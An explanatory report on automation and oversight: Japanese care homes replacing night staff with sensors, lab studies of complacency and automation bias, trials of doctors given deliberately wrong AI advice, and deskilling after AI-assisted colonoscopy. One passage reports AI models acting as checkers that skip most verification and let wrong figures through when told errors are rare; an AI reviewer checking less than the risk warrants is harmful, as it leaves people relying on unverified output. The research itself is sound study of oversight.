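The ministry has since studied 12 more private homes, which tried to operate at 3:0.9 between the summer of 2025 and January 2026. Its report on them, *介護テクノロジー等による生産性向上の取組に関する調査及び効果測定事業 報告書* (2026), is meant partly to inform the next revision of fees and rules. The ministry had looked for homes that were already enthusiastic about technology, so an average home would probably find the change harder.

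Each home planned to take some staff off the normal rota. These staff waited or did work other than direct care, and the ministry left that time out of the ratio because it treated them as helpers. They could still step in when, for example, several residents called at once.

| Home | Residents per worker before | After, with helper time | After, without helper time | Plans to apply for 3:0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
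| Fukuoka | 2.72 | 2.91 | – | Later |
| Tochigi | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.08 | No |
| Tokyo (Takaido) | 2.50 | 2.71 | 2.88 | No |
| Kanagawa (Kawasaki) | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.58 | Considering |
| Tokyo (Kameari) | 2.87 | 2.98 | 2.98 | Preparing |
| Saitama (Kuki) | 2.40 | 2.21 | – | No |
| Osaka | 2.90 | 2.92 | 3.36 | Preparing |
| Hyogo (Kobe) | 2.50 | 2.06 | 2.16 | Thinks it too difficult |
| Tokyo (Mizumoto) | 2.51 | 2.95 | 3.34 | Preparing |
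| Hyogo (Asago) | 2.92 | 2.70 | – | Hesitant |
| Shizuoka | 2.70 | 2.78 | 2.83 | Undecided |
| Saitama (Nishi-Omiya) | 2.48 | 2.58 | 2.61 | No |

Only the homes in Osaka and Mizumoto went above three residents per staff member, and no home did when helpers' time was included. Leaving helpers out makes sense for checking whether a home could meet the legal standard, which counts only care workers and nurses. Including them gives a better idea of how many people were around to hear a call for help. Even with helpers included, four homes finished with more staff per resident than they had at the start.

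Three homes were preparing to apply and one was considering it. The Tochigi home had plenty of staff and wanted to attract customers with generous care. The Kobe home could not reduce its nurses, so the whole cut would have fallen on its care workers. The managers in Asago doubted they would gain anything. They had already gone back to their old routine because they had too few people to keep up the new division of work. A lower legal minimum does not lead to fewer staff if homes prefer or need to stay above it.

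Some of the results were encouraging. The share of staff with low stress scores rose from 47% to 54%, and average overtime was 6.6 hours a month, down from 7.1 in the same months a year earlier. By the end, 72% of staff were at least fairly satisfied with the changes.

Direct care also rose, from 227 to 252 minutes in an eight-hour day, but part of the increase comes from how the ministry counted. In the later surveys, it included any direct care that helpers gave but left out their other work. This raises the share of direct care even if residents receive no more of it.

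Residents' wellbeing scores got worse. Staff rated each resident on the WHO-5, a five-question wellbeing questionnaire scored out of 25. The share of residents with at least 20 points fell from 31% to 20%, and the share with six or fewer rose from 5% to 11%. More than half of the residents were 90 or older, so some would probably have declined anyway, and the ministry had no comparison group of homes that changed nothing. The managers of one home also suspected that staff had judged residents differently from one survey to the next. Even so, a home with results like these would fail the ministry's test unless it could show that something else had caused the decline.

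Managers were more positive than ordinary staff about the effect on motivation. At the end of the trial, 43 of 181 staff reported a decline on each of the two questions about motivation, while 35 reported an improvement on one and 42 on the other. The difference matters because managers decide whether a trial has succeeded, while ordinary staff work the shifts with fewer workers that follow.

### What happened when fewer people were on duty

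The home in Kawasaki reduced its night staff from two to one. Some workers thought the old arrangement had left them with time to spare. But one person could not cope when several residents called at once, and residents probably waited longer for help after a sensor or call button went off. Some residents felt sorry for the lone worker and got up without calling. The ministry reports that falls among residents who did this increased, though it gives no number.

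The residents had noticed that there were fewer staff and changed their own behaviour, which no test of the sensors would have predicted. The home also realised that a lone night worker could not travel in an ambulance with a resident, so a relative would have to go instead. Its managers want to keep the new arrangement whether or not they apply for the 3:0.9 standard, which the home doesn't need because it has about 2.5 residents per worker.

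In Asago the new division of work sometimes left only one person providing direct care on a floor. During one of these periods, a resident stood up from a wheelchair. Nobody was hurt, but the managers concluded that the change had increased the risk of falls. In Takaido the managers removed a night shift before finding out how much time the technology had saved. This caused confusion, and the morning staff complained.

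Other homes did better. Staff in Tochigi used to enter rooms every two or three hours at night, and some residents woke, got up and fell. After the home installed cameras with software that detects movement, staff could check on residents without disturbing them. Falls dropped from 61 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, although it is unclear from the report whether the second figure covers a full year. In Mizumoto, one of the two homes that passed 3:1, managers reported far fewer accidents and near misses. Neither home had a comparison group, and other changes may have helped, but these cases are evidence that fewer room visits can make residents safer.

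The Tochigi home achieved this with about two residents per worker, so it reduced the rounds without losing many of the staff who could respond to an alert. It normally has two people on at night and adds a third when one of them is a foreign worker. It plans to use recordings from the cameras for training, and hopes that two people will then be enough on those nights too.

### Missed falls and dismissed alerts

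A separate part of the study covered ten facilities with monitors for every resident: two nursing homes, three geriatric health facilities and five group homes for people with dementia. In the nursing homes, the time a night worker spent on direct care and rounds fell from 291 to 189 minutes in a ten-hour night. In the group homes it fell from 200 to 140 minutes, and the share of workers who got an unbroken hour's rest rose from 41% to 62%.

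The ministry used results like these to estimate that a night worker in a fully monitored nursing home could look after about 1.3 times as many residents. The figure is an average from ten homes over three years, ranging from a home where the number of residents per worker would fall by a quarter to one where it would nearly double. The ministry adjusted for the work of extra staff in the homes that had them.

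The estimate still assumes that staff who save time on care can look after more residents. In the two nursing homes from the latest trial, only 11 of the 102 minutes saved came from rounds. Nearly half came from helping residents to use the toilet or changing their pads. Better timing may have made some of this help unnecessary, or residents may have received less of it, and it is impossible to tell which from the minutes alone. It is also hard to tell from an average how often two residents need help at once, which limits how many a lone worker can look after.

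The incidents in these facilities show how monitoring can fail. At one, a worker entered a room and found a resident sitting on the edge of the bed, but the sensor that should have detected this had not gone off. At another, staff had set a camera to warn them if a resident at high risk of falling started to get up. The camera gave no warning, and a worker found the resident sitting unhurt on the floor beside the bed.

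In a third case, the system worked and sent an alert that a resident was getting up. A worker looked at the camera, saw no movement and went to help somebody else. A colleague later found the resident sitting on the floor by the bed. Complacency is one possible explanation, but the worker did check, and another resident was waiting.

In both cases where the resident was on the floor, a worker found them only after going to the room for another reason. A home that cuts unnecessary visits also loses these accidental checks, which nobody counts as supervision. Falls are most likely to go unnoticed when both the sensor and the remaining staff miss them, as in the example in the previous section.

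The facilities responded by restoring some human checks. The first decided to do more rounds that did not depend on the sensor. The second reset its equipment and told staff to check regularly on people at high risk, in person or by camera. The third now requires a visit whenever one of these residents sets off an alert. A worker who is busy must ask a colleague to go, which is impossible for someone working alone at night.

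An alert is also of little use if nobody is free to answer it. At one facility, a sensor went off while the staff were busy. About three minutes later, they found the resident in the corridor, where another resident had helped them into a wheelchair. At one of the 12 private homes, staff noticed a sensor error but left it all day because they expected it to correct itself.

The old way of working had serious faults too. One nursing home with more than 100 beds had a call system that could handle only a few alarms at a time, so every night some alarms did not sound until someone had dealt with an earlier one. Staff there also said that they learned of a fall only when somebody found the resident. A monitor that misses some falls may still be a large improvement on this.

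### Workers' doubts and unused equipment

Many workers in the private homes worried that the real aim was to employ fewer people. In Kobe this fear dominated the early discussions, and residents also asked whether the service would get worse. Staff in Kuki argued that each floor needed someone to watch it because so many residents were high-risk. The home had promised extra cameras to make up for the smaller staff, but the ministry reports that the cameras did not arrive in time. In Osaka, many day workers found the job easier once others had taken over the chores, but experienced night workers were more reluctant to change.

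Several homes had hardly used the equipment they already owned. Staff at the Osaka and Kobe homes had monitors but still visited every resident every two hours. In Shizuoka, where some workers trusted the monitors much less than others did, staff relied on the screen alone for only one of five nightly rounds and also checked the rooms on the other four. Five of the home's beds had built-in sensors that staff barely used because nobody had explained them properly.

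Other homes used their monitors in a way that created more work. Staff at Kameari could see every small movement and kept going to check, and they got so many alerts that they grew used to them. Managers restricted alerts to about five of 25 beds, mainly those of dying residents, and repeatedly told staff that the monitors were not there to prevent accidents. Kuki's managers also cut back on alerts. Fewer alerts are easier for staff to take seriously, but the home then needs another way to notice when other residents get up.

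Some workers also kept checking after they no longer had to. When one nursing home stopped its scheduled rounds, a few staff still visited often because they were worried, and some experienced workers went to check on residents without looking at the camera first. Staff at a group home said they found it harder to look away once they could see residents moving on camera. Validation does not make everyone less watchful, at least in the first few months.

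### Have homes with robots employed fewer people?

Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, found the opposite using 2017 survey data on Japanese nursing homes, where "robots" included monitoring systems as well as machines that help to lift people. Homes that adopt robots may differ from others in many ways, such as being richer or better managed. The researchers therefore used differences in robot subsidies between prefectures, which gave otherwise similar homes different incentives to buy robots.

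The study found that adopting robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and that homes had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which would make sense if they had fewer burdensome duties, such as night shifts. These estimates are reliable only if the subsidies for robots affected employment solely through robot adoption. If prefectures with generous subsidies also helped homes recruit in other ways, the estimates would overstate the benefits of robots.

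This is good evidence against the idea that homes buy robots mainly to get rid of staff. It doesn't settle what happened to supervision, because a home can employ more people in total while having fewer on duty at night. The data also come from before 2018. At that time, homes could not yet use sensors to qualify for the bonus with fewer night staff, let alone to go below the legal minimum.

### What the government does not measure

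The tests that homes must pass and their yearly reviews don't measure whether staff can still do the work without the technology. A night worker who makes rounds learns how each resident normally breathes and sleeps, and which small changes mean trouble. Someone who mostly watches a screen may learn this more slowly or not at all. A home could meet all the ministry's conditions every year while its staff gradually lost this knowledge, and the loss might go unnoticed until the system broke down.

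The trials were also too short to reveal such a loss. The longest lasted about five months, and many of the staff had already spent years making rounds in person. Like the first supervisors of the automated plants Bainbridge described, they had skills that their successors may lack, and under the 2021 change a smaller share of them may be certified care workers. The ministry could test how much this matters by switching off the monitors for a few supervised nights each year and comparing what new and experienced workers notice.

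## Do people stop watching a system that keeps being right?

People tend to watch a reliable system less closely, mainly when they are also doing other work. Some care workers in Japan kept visiting residents after their care home ended its scheduled rounds, but the trials there lasted only a few months. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have studied the question in laboratories, where they can choose when a system fails and count how many failures people notice.

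### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) explain the method in detail in an earlier report on the work, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks in a simple flight simulation, each in its own window on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of its window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task had four temperature and pressure gauges, and a pointer that moved away from the centre meant a malfunction. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable times.

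Participants practiced by hand for ten minutes before software took over the gauges. When the software detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

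The groups differed only in how reliable the software was, and whether that changed over the four half-hour sessions.

| Software | Malfunctions left to the person, per ten minutes | Share of these that people detected |
|---|---|---|
| Always catches 87.5% | 2 | Low throughout |
| Always catches 56.25% | 7 | Low throughout |
| Alternates between the two every ten minutes | 2 or 7 | Above 80% after the fourth block |

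The difference was significant in every ten-minute block except the first. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off, so people had to find all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved but still did worse than those who had worked with alternating reliability. The alternating group handled the joystick and the fuel just as well as the constant group, so it did not do better by neglecting those tasks.

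People watched the constant version that missed seven of 16 malfunctions no more closely than the one that missed two. The number of failures can't explain the result either. The alternating software missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, fewer than the worse constant version, yet people caught a larger share of the ones it missed.

The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form an early impression of a device and stop questioning it if the device keeps behaving the same way. The impression cannot settle if the software's behavior changes every ten minutes. This is only an interpretation, because the experiment measured what people detected and not what they believed. If it is right, it is a problem for supervising validated systems, because validation is supposed to establish the steady performance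 that leads people to stop questioning a system.

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1997 replication by the same three researchers. The researchers moved the gauges from the side of the screen to the centre and people still missed failures, so the gauges' position could not fully explain the misses.

### When monitoring is the only task

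In the 1993 paper's second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability was constant.

An earlier attempt to find complacency had failed, perhaps for this reason. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task with an automated aid that failed twice in two hours. People responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. According to Prinzel, Parasuraman's team thought the session was too short and gave people only one thing to monitor.

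Competing tasks also seem to have interfered with monitoring in real incidents. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, discusses an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. The most common reason for failing to monitor was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. A night worker in a care home who has to help some residents while watching the others on a screen is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks.

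An institution could therefore protect oversight by giving supervisors nothing else to do. But this removes most of the saving from automation, and it may not work for long. Even the better software in these experiments missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, while someone who watches a good system may wait weeks for a miss.

Later researchers made failures much rarer. Molloy and Parasuraman used a single failure in a 1996 experiment, and Bailey and Scerbo did so over three sessions in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007). Bailey and Scerbo's participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. They monitored less well when the monitoring was more demanding, when they had more experience of the system, and when the system was more reliable. The last result is direct evidence, which the 1993 experiment did not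 provide, that people supervise more reliable systems less well.

### How people come to miss failures

At least three things could explain such results, and each calls for a different response. One is that people move their attention to other work. This probably explains most of the effect in 1993, because the effect disappeared when people had no other work to do. Moving attention elsewhere can also be sensible.

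Vigilance also declines over time. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, a set of research notes, traces the finding to Mackworth's "Clock Test" of 1948, in which people detected fewer signals after about half an hour on watch. The notes also describe a 1979 study by Parasuraman, who found that people become worse at telling signals from background only if the task loads their memory and events come quickly. In other tasks, they mainly become more reluctant to report a signal. The 1993 sessions lasted half an hour, which left little time for either kind of decline. Shorter watches should reduce the decline, but they don't help a worker who is busy with another task.

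Rarity itself lowers the share of signals that people detect. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models that borrows the idea from research on people, treats this effect as well documented.

According to signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, the effect can be large even for a perfectly alert observer. Suppose a display gives a noisy reading, and faults raise it by two standard deviations on average. If half of all readings come from faults, an observer who wants to be right as often as possible should report any reading more than one standard deviation above normal, and will catch 84% of the faults. If only 1% of readings come from faults, the best threshold rises to about 3.3 standard deviations, because nearly all moderately high readings come from noise. The observer then catches only about 10% of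 the faults.

This observer treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed fault is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold returns to one standard deviation. The observer then catches 84% of faults again, but also raises a false alarm on 16% of normal readings. A supervisor who annoys colleagues with false alarms every day and sees a real fault once a year has good reason to drift towards the higher threshold.

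### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency and automation bias can lead to the same accident. A care worker is complacent if they don't check because the sensor hasn't sounded an alarm. Automation bias occurs when a doctor accepts a system's wrong diagnosis despite evidence against it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that the two overlap because attention is central to both, and reports that they occur in experts as well as novices.

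Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated spacecraft life-support system to study the overlap. When something breaks, an automated aid offers a diagnosis, which the operator can check by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each reading is hidden until clicked and then appears for ten seconds, so the researchers know what each person looked at. Two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses.

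In two earlier studies with this kind of simulation, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, so the errors came mostly from incomplete checking rather than misplaced trust in the recommendation.

But some people check the system's output and still miss its errors. Manzey and colleagues found signs that some participants dismissed readings that contradicted the automated aid, and that others opened the right readings without taking them in. Bainbridge had earlier observed that operators can copy numbers into a log without taking them in. A record that a supervisor opened a file is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

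Wrong advice can also make people perform worse than they would with no advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots dealt with simulated icing. Correct advice from an aid improved their decisions a lot, but with wrong advice they did worse than pilots without an aid, even though they could feel cues that contradicted it. Performance suffered more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the ice.

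### When checking less is sensible

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and even the best schedule for checking them will miss some failures.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model of how much checking is worthwhile. An AI's draft contains an error with probability q. If it does, the chance that the reviewer has not found the error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. An error takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and leads to c minutes of lost time if nobody does.

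Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. The average saving is q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ minutes, which shrinks as checking goes on. It falls to one minute when the chance of an undetected error, qe^(−V/κ), reaches κ/(c − R), and the reviewer should stop then. If the chance is below that level at the start, the reviewer should not check at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and an undetected error wastes 600 minutes, so the stopping point is about 0.85%. The following figures come from the same formula.

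| AI's true error rate | Rate the reviewer believes | Minutes of checking | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 85 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, a sensible reviewer goes from catching nearly all errors to catching none, yet fewer errors get through than before. An experimenter who recorded only the share caught would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become severely complacent. The last row shows actual complacency, in a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times better than it is, works much faster, and misses ten times as many errors as a well-informed reviewer of the same AI.

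The difference lies in what the reviewer knows, and knowing enough takes a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts without finding a single error to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. A reviewer who stops before then also stops learning whether checking was still worthwhile.

The losses in the model also include those that fall on other people. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), another theoretical paper, distinguishes the quality of a final decision from the decision-maker's own benefit minus the effort of gathering information. A tired night worker may benefit from skipping a check that a resident would have wanted. Checking less can therefore be rational for the supervisor even when it leaves too little oversight for the risk.

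The objection does apply to the 1993 experiment. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on other tasks, and a malfunction that nobody noticed corrected itself after ten seconds, so ignoring the gauges had little consequence. But participants with software whose reliability alternated had the same instructions and found most of the failures. Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) calculates that the best checking schedule is the same however reliable the software is. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable software departed from that schedule with worse results. But those people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient.

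### How to tell complacency from sensible checking

A better experiment would tell people how often the system fails, set a known penalty for each missed failure and each minute of checking, and record where they look. The researchers could then calculate the best checking strategy and compare each person's checking with it. They could also raise the penalty for a miss, which would lead a sensible checker to look more often but not a complacent one. Another useful test would give two groups the same true failure rate but start one group with a long run of successes.

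No study described here does all of this with people. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the best schedule afterwards, while Manzey and colleagues recorded checks without working out how many were worthwhile. Lijo controlled the stated error rate and the costs, but used AI models to check figures in company briefs. The models checked more when told that errors were more common, though they tended to check everything or nothing. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they were told the true rate.

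There is good evidence that people miss more failures when a system is steady and reliable, and some evidence that they check less well than they could. It is still unclear how much of the decline in monitoring is a mistake.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice

Most recent experiments with professionals test the narrower question of whether people follow an AI when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and for half of the doctors the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

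Doctors with error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, since the flawed-advice group's score also includes three cases with correct advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from help that the flawed-advice group did not get rather than harm from bad advice.

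A trial from September 2026 shows why an unaided comparison group matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, but doctors who could not see it also did so 38.8% of the time, because difficult cases lead both doctors and AI to make errors. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant.

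Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. Some doctors probably made errors by following its advice, but it helped more than it hurt. The cases were unusually hard, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

Wrong advice also misleads people when they think it comes from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment led by Gaube, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced participants' accuracy whatever the label, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

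People seem to resist bad advice better if they have already given their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement in 29. The harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where participants also answered first, cadets at the US military academy at West Point switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

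These rates look much lower than the drop in radiologists' accuracy in the mammography experiment, but the comparison is rough because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Studies of switching also don't count people who never look because the system raised no alarm.

Experts may also be only moderately good at noticing errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. If every disagreement overturned the AI's rating, these reviewers would improve the results only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. That threshold would be lower if missed errors did more harm than wrong corrections. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found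 that users also missed small but important errors made by AI agents that operate a computer.

### Does a good start make people trust AI too much?

The mammography experiment came closer to testing a system that keeps being right than a study in which the AI gives wrong advice in half of its cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the radiologists' later mistakes.

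*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online participants who checked carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three of ten suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no difference to how often participants corrected later suggestions. However, three correct suggestions are a very short track record, and the participants had not used the system for long.

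The experiment described earlier, in which recruiters read CVs less carefully when they had a better AI, is stronger evidence that quality reduces effort. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, is evidence on the other side. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, so there was no sign that doctors were copying its conclusions. The analysis did not test whether doctors using the chatbot would have caught a serious mistake.

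### Which remedies work?

Varying the software's reliability worked very well in the laboratory. In the 1992 report, people and software together also caught more malfunctions when reliability varied, although the software was worse on average than the better constant version. With a good system, this would be a poor choice. Suppose that software misses 1% of faults and complacent staff catch 30% of those, so that seven of every 1,000 faults go unnoticed. If managers made the software miss 10% half of the time, and staff became alert enough to catch 80% of its misses, 11 of every 1,000 would go unnoticed. Planting harmless fake failures, as airports do with false images in baggage screening, does not make the software miss more real faults.

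Some evidence supports returning the task to people at intervals. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated. Performance did not suffer when manual work resumed, but while a task was automated, people reported noticing only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities in how the software did it. The experiment did not test whether the manual periods made people better at catching failures. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people were better at catching failures after a single ten-minute period of manual monitoring.

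It also helps to let trainees see the system fail. In the life-support studies, people who had never experienced a failure in training were more likely to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. Manzey and colleagues found that failures changed people's behaviour more than good experiences did. Prinzel notes that trust recovers after a failure if nothing else goes wrong, so the benefit may not last and trainers would probably have to repeat the exercise.

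Telling people that a system can fail appears to help much less than letting them see it fail. The participants in 1993 knew that their software was imperfect, and the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is hard to reconcile with the life-support results unless people learn something from seeing a failure that they don't learn from a warning. Even then, seeing failures seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

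Financial incentives had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The people who caught the most errors had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier. But the researchers could not randomly assign scepticism, so it is uncertain whether making staff more sceptical would help. Explanations of the AI's output do not reliably help either, and can increase trust in wrong advice, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

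The effort of reporting an error mattered more. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one, and these participants corrected fewer errors. The requirement was meant to make them more careful, but it gave them a reason to click "correct", which took less work. Making errors easier to find should reduce the number that get through. In Lijo's example with an AI that errs 10% of the time, halving the time needed to find an error would halve the number of errors that get through and cut a sensible reviewer's checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

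## Do clinicians lose skill when AI assistance becomes routine?

Clinicians may lose some skill, but the evidence is thin and conflicting. In a Polish study, after AI became part of their routine, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in fewer patients when they worked without it. A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline after doctors stopped using AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

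Most experiments on complacency tested people while a system was running. Researchers have to test people with the system off to find out whether they have lost skill.

### The Polish study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the lining of the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

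Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The tool then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared diagnostic examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months afterwards. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, because doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

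| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be quite small. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

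Doctors also found fewer adenomas per examination, 0.43 compared with 0.54 before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists this among the objections to the study because the difference was not statistically significant. But the number fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, so this result is little evidence against deskilling. A better objection is that the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. However, advanced adenomas are usually larger and easier to see, so doctors who looked less carefully might have missed only the small ones.

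The fall was also larger among the five women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two thirds of them patients of the five women. With so few doctors, this difference probably reflects those five individuals more than women in general.

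### Other explanations for the fall

Some other change at the clinics that winter could have lowered detection. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics that went without AI over the same six months. If detection had also fallen at such clinics, AI could not have been the main cause.

More of the later patients were men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the fall in adenoma detection more striking. But the later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in only 14.8% of patients under 60, compared with 35.6% of those aged 60 or over. On those figures, the share of older patients would have to drop by almost 30 percentage points to explain the whole fall, and a three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller drop. Other differences between the patients are harder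 to rule out, because the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

The clinics had also become much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have hurried. Hurrying is usually checked by measuring how long doctors inspect the bowel as they withdraw the camera, but the researchers had no data on this.

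The date of the examination determined whether it used AI. If staff knew which days had AI, they could have booked higher-risk patients on those days, which would have lowered detection on the others. This can't explain the whole fall in detection, because the rate across all the later examinations, with and without AI, was only 24.0%.

Luck may also have played a part. A clinic that does unusually well in one three-month period tends to do less well in the next, an effect called regression to the mean. Rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two clinics that began highest, at 39.7% and 29.4%, but by only 3.8 and 0.8 points at the two that began at 22.9% and 21.7%. Regression to the mean could explain why the highest rates fell most, but it could explain the overall fall only if all four clinics together had an unusually good autumn.

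### How skill loss could flatter AI in trials

In many trials of AI for colonoscopy, the same doctors examine some patients with AI and others without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the unaided examinations in such trials may not represent normal practice. If using AI has made the doctors worse at working without it, their unaided results are worse than they would otherwise be, and the trial exaggerates the benefit of AI.

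Let b be the doctors' detection rate before they ever used AI, u their unaided rate after using it, and a their rate with AI. The trial measures a − u, which equals (a − b) + (b − u), where a − b is the improvement over the old way of working and b − u is the loss in unaided performance. In the Polish figures, a − b is −3.1 points and b − u is 6.0, so a − u is 2.9. A trial at these clinics that winter would have shown doctors finding adenomas in about three more patients per hundred with AI than without it, even though their rate with AI was about three per hundred lower than their rate in the autumn, before they began using it.

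These calculations measure AI's effect only if AI caused the fall, and the 2.9-point difference could be due to chance. But they show how a trial could badly mislead a hospital. A manager who compared days with and without AI would find the tool more useful as the doctors got worse, and might conclude that unaided doctors were not worth keeping.

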